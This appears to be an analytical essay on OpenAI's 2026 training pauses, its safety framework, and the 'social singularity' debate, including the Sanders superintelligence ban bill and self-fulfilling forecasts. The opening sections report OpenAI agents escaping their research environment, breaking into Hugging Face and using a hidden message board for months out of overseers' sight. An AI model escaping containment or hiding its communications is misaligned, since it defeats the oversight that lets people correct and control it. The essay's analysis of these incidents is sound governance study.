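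OpenAI stopped the run. This fits a rule the company had published in August that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false positive. Here an if-then commitment seems to have worked. It was narrow, the trigger was easy to observe, and the people who received the alert could act without asking anyone to give up a product.

By 25 September OpenAI had also suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the work was safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. When that turned out to be false, OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest.

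That wording describes a decision, not a rule. Under the framework, OpenAI has promised only to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient if they don't work as expected. Someone could still argue that a pause followed from the general promise of adequate safeguards for Critical models during development, since OpenAI could no longer be confident that it had them. But OpenAI had not published a rule in advance that a failed assumption in one training run would stop all the others.

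OpenAI set conditions for ending the pause. It would first confirm that the gap was closed, then have people attack the system to look for other gaps. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes a broader condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could not check when OpenAI was confident enough. The pause delayed research, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept working throughout.

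The September escape is also evidence of what the August pause achieved. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades OpenAI had made to its research environments during the pause were insufficient. The gap appeared 23 days after the large run restarted. But staff learned of this escape within minutes, whereas agents had used the hidden message board for months. The pause seems to have made detection much better but improved containment too little. In the model, s rose more than r.

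Another delay followed on 28 September, when OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The framework already included a promise to release only models with adequate safeguards, so this delay was closer to following a rule than the wider pause was. In its statement, OpenAI did not say how high the bar was or who measured it. The statement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the company had other reasons to look careful.

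### Who decides that the sign has appeared

Someone has to check whether a trigger has been reached. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached the thresholds, and had moved the team's senior researchers to other teams. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the move. OpenAI denied the report. Bilge, who relays both accounts, works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

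The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a company can spread a team's members around and still consider the work intact. Someone at OpenAI was still assessing models, since Astra received its Critical rating less than two weeks later. But scattered researchers report to managers who have models to finish, and they can't object together as they could in a team with its own head. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI weakened its risk assessment in the same month that the assessment first produced a warning.

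Bilge also recalls that in 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised 20 percent of its computing power to the work over four years. OpenAI closed the team within a year.

Even a strong team would not make the final decision. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and top management can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has to stop, even though it would lose time and money by stopping.

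Competition makes the temptation worse. *AI 2027*'s follow-up, which graded its predictions, found that the leading AI company in 2025 was at most two months ahead of its rivals. A full two-week halt would use up a quarter of a two-month lead. OpenAI foresaw this and wrote an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the exception still lets the least careful company affect how careful the others are.

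A law can make such promises harder to drop. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can change the framework if they publish their reasons, so the law holds a company only to the current wording of its promise. In late 2025 OpenAI was earning $1 million about every half hour, so even a short pause would cost it much more than the fine.

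## When the expectation of a singularity is what disrupts society

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were responses to what its systems had done or could already do, but people also respond to what they think AI will do later. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that these expectations could disrupt society before anyone builds a superintelligence. Jedlička separates two events that most writers treat as one: a technological singularity, which is the arrival of a particular kind of AI, and a "social singularity", which is a break in how society works that people cause because they expect that AI to arrive. The social singularity could also prevent the technological one.

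### How a prediction can make itself true or false

Jedlička's basic example is a run on a bank, which the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948 to explain self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a bank owes its customers $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans, so it can repay everyone if it has time to collect the loans. Then a rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and all the customers ask for their money at once. The bank has to sell its loans in a hurry and gets only 80 cents on the dollar, or $76 million. With its cash, it has $86 million, which is too little to repay everyone, so it fails because its customers believed a rumour that was false when it started.

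A prediction can also defeat itself. If the central bank hears the same rumour and lends the bank $90 million against its loans, every customer who wants to withdraw can do so, and the panic stops. The bank survives, and the rumour looks mistaken. Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself therefore depends on who believes it and what they can do about it.

Expectations of a singularity could also either hasten it or hold it back. Investors who believe that superintelligence is near can pay for data centres that speed its arrival, while voters who believe the same can elect a government that bans it.

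Jedlička's best historical example is Karl Marx's prediction of a conflict between workers and the owners of capital. Some movements tried to bring the conflict about, and others organised to stop them. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health and accident insurance for workers, partly to draw them away from the socialists. Marx's prediction may have helped to cause revolutions in some countries and prevent them in others.

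### Jedlička's five mechanisms

Jedlička was criticising scenarios in which people gradually lose control of their economies and governments to AI without putting up much of a fight. He thinks that five mechanisms make such a smooth decline unlikely:

- *Interpretation:* People act on what they think AI means for them. If a badly run company lays off staff and the public blames AI, the public's belief matters more politically than the real cause.
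- *Mobilisation:* People who share an interpretation organise. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their living, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He sees early signs in hunger strikes and in the campaign by American screenwriters for rules on AI.
- *Lock-in:* Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to let anyone download and modify their models.
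- *Differences between political systems:* The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protections for workers, China's government controls both the technology and the public discussion of it, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. The same AI system could therefore cause unrest in one place and little in another.
- *Attachment and resistance:* In one experiment, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may defend it politically, while others may feel that it limits their freedom and rebel.

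Much of this evidence concerns technologies that people already had. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites, whom Jedlička also cites, attacked power looms that were threatening their work, and the railway companies fought over tracks they had already laid. These cases show that societies influence technology, but the bank run and Marx are better evidence for the influence of expectations.

Jedlička gives no date or probability and allows that the mechanisms might operate over decades, so his argument is closer to a thought experiment than to a forecast. But his definition supplies two tests. People must be reacting to the expected approach of a singularity, and their reaction must be strong enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI, so protest or delay alone does not count.

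### "In the singularity", and then on the eve of it

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the world was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". On 25 July 2026 he told the podcast Relentless that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By December he was telling another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Tom Sanders, Newsweek, 2026).

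Taken literally, these statements are in the wrong order. They fit together better if Altman means a gradual change with no clear start, but then it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) similarly notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, on Altman's view, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, proposed a stricter standard, under which AI in a singularity would escape human control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face met only the first condition, and only briefly. They were still trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney also wrote that Altman was wrong, in *Sam Altman says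 we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

It is hard to find anyone who changed course because of the July statement. Altman made it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and journalists covered the two together. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence less than six weeks later, his office gave a detailed account of the break-in but did not mention Altman's statement.

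The term "superintelligence" has nevertheless spread, but a new name is easy to adopt, so it is weak evidence of a new policy. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would say "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* explains the change by pointing to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The US standards agency now has a web page headed *Super intelligence*, but the work it describes is ordinary research, testing and standards.

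Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" may be more important. If a government believes this, it has a reason to race, which gives its rivals a reason to race too. The belief could then make superintelligence arrive sooner.

In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, but it did not call for a slowdown. Four days later Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. The two governments at least sounded more alike than Jedlička's emphasis on political differences suggests.

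### A ban on something that does not exist yet

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

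*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence as either AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second definition sets a much lower bar than Chalmers's, and someone could argue that current systems already meet it.

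The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Others concern deceiving people, hacking computers and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors described current models in their press release as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. By that account, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems. This is a strong objection to the drafting. Sanders and Casar want to stop work on the most advanced systems, but Casar also said he did not want to pause all AI and was excited about medical breakthroughs. A model that can write research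 code might be useful for both AI research and medicine.

The think tank ITIF (2026) warned that a ban would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic gains. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

We can separate the effects of the expectation from those of other causes by supposing that superintelligence is impossible. In that case, requiring approval for powerful systems could still make sense, because OpenAI's agents did break into another company, but the permanent ban would have no purpose.

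In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors cited both the danger of what might come next and incidents that had already happened, including the break-in. They also wanted to hold AI companies to their promises to halt development when safeguards were inadequate, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. This complaint was unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training for two weeks.

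In November, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He later suggested a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone, which he thought might win Republican votes. The timing suggests he was reacting to that estimate, though he was worried about where the trend might lead.

The bill therefore partly meets Jedlička's first test, since fear of a future AI is one of its causes, but it does not meet the second because it has not yet changed what any company may build.

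### Students who avoid computing

Enrolment in computing degrees has fallen in the United States, and students have had plenty of bad news about jobs. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported thousands of job cuts linked to AI, in industries from technology to airlines.

Students who start a degree in 2026 are certainly acting on an expectation, because they will probably look for work in 2030. But they don't need to believe in a singularity to worry about that job market, because they can see recent graduates struggling to find entry-level programming work. Hardly any students were worried about superintelligence after the dot-com crash of 2000, yet the number of new computing students at American research universities fell by about half.

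What students do instead of studying computing would be a better test of what they expect from AI. If they expected it to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, accounting or law would not seem much safer than computing, and many might skip university. If they are moving from computing to other subjects, they probably expect trouble for programmers rather than the end of skilled work.

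The prediction that programmers will have no jobs could also be self-defeating. If AI turns out to need many human programmers to direct it, the students who avoided computing in 2026 will have created a shortage by 2030, and wages will rise for those who stayed in the field.

### Votes on data centres

In November 2026 Americans voted on data centres. Opposition to them crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to President Trump, both oppose data centres. ABC News reports that Americans have also grown more concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

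Worries about electricity bills and water use are enough to explain a vote against a data centre. Building it 200 miles away would address a worry about the town's water, but not a fear of superintelligence. Some voters may have had both worries, but we can't tell how many from the results. A survey could ask voters whether they would accept the same building if it used as much power and water but stored films instead of training AI.

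National politicians have mixed the two kinds of reason more openly. In March, Sanders introduced a Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. PC Gamer reports that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were concerned about the environment, utilities and jobs, and that Sanders also spoke of "our very survival".

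*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the bill's findings, which quote the people who build AI. They include Elon Musk's claim that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and a prediction by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The bill uses these forecasts, which might otherwise attract investors, to argue for stopping the construction of data centres.

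Expectations may also lie behind the local complaints. Companies build data centres partly for existing customers and partly because they and their investors expect AI to become far more capable. If that expectation accounts for much of the construction, it has already helped to raise electricity demand in towns where few people think about superintelligence. So far, investment may be a better example than protest of how expectations redirect AI, though many investors may only be hoping for ordinary profits.

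### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

A common political criticism is that talk of superintelligence serves the people trying to build it. Investors will pay more for a company that might soon make the most powerful technology in history than for one that sells office software. Even warnings can help, because a product dangerous enough to need special laws sounds impressive, and small rivals may struggle to afford compliance. Jedlička thinks vested interests, mostly financial, shape much of the debate. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers of Altman's 2025 essay accused him of "shameless hype". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements sound more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

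Another criticism is that people who believe the singularity has already begun may think it is too late to debate whether to build superintelligence, and argue only about which company or country should build it first.

But a claim can be true even if someone benefits from it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, and house fires are a real danger. The company's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, such as the fire brigade's records.

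An interested person's statement deserves less weight the more likely they were to make it even if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a singularity has begun, and that Altman would announce it with 90 percent probability if it had and 80 percent if it hadn't. His announcement should raise your estimate only to about 22 percent. METR's measurements deserve more weight because they could more easily have come out the other way, even though METR depended on Anthropic for the data.

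Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. OpenAI's safety researcher gained no obvious commercial advantage by endorsing a ban on what the company is trying to build. In December Altman said that governments would need to limit how fast and how far self-improvement goes, though he admitted that this was hard for a natural "tech accelerationist" to accept. His statement is less clearly against his interest, because the details of such limits could still favour OpenAI. But if governments can set limits that work, uncontrolled self-improvement is not inevitable.

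Critics of the industry also have interests. ABC News reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates had been rushing out AI proposals, and a politician who needs an issue may exaggerate the dangers of AI. Companies that need money may likewise exaggerate its promise.

### Forecasting something that can react

As these examples suggest, publishing a forecast of a singularity may change how likely one is, because readers react to the forecast. If a forecaster publishes a probability of q, and the true probability after people have read the forecast is f(q), then the forecast is accurate only if q = f(q).

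Suppose an AI disaster has an 80 percent chance of happening if nobody hears a warning, and publishing a higher figure makes governments take more precautions. If q is the published forecast, let the real chance after publication be f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. A forecaster who publishes 80 percent lowers the real chance to 32 percent and looks badly wrong. A forecast of 50 percent would be exactly right, because the precautions it prompts would lower the real chance to 50 percent.

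Now suppose a forecast sets off a race instead. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The accurate forecast is again 50 percent, but this time publishing it raises the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points. A perfect score therefore can't show whether a forecast helped or did harm.

The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can in principle publish a forecast that stays accurate after voters react to it, provided that their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be harder than answering the original question. The same warning about AI could frighten one government into seeking a treaty and another into racing. The scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, was meant to show the dangers of racing, but a reader could mainly conclude that the race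 had begun.

A planner who uses the formula p × r × L therefore can't treat p as fixed. Publishing a frightening forecast is itself an action that may do good or harm, and it may change p before anyone has adopted the measure under discussion. Forecasters could be tested without this problem by sealing some of their predictions and opening them later to see who forecasts well, although a sealed prediction can't warn anybody.

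A forecast can fail even if nobody heeded it. The 1960 forecast of infinite population failed mainly because couples had fewer children for reasons unrelated to the forecast. To show that a warning prevented what it predicted, someone has to find people who acted because of it.

The idea of a singularity can disrupt society even when it is meant as a thought experiment. If other people believe it will happen, they may choose careers, invest money or write laws as if they were carrying out a plan. The head teacher could safely imagine 800 extra children because nobody else heard about them. If the local newspaper had reported that they were coming, some parents might have moved their children to another school, and a developer might have bought the field next door.
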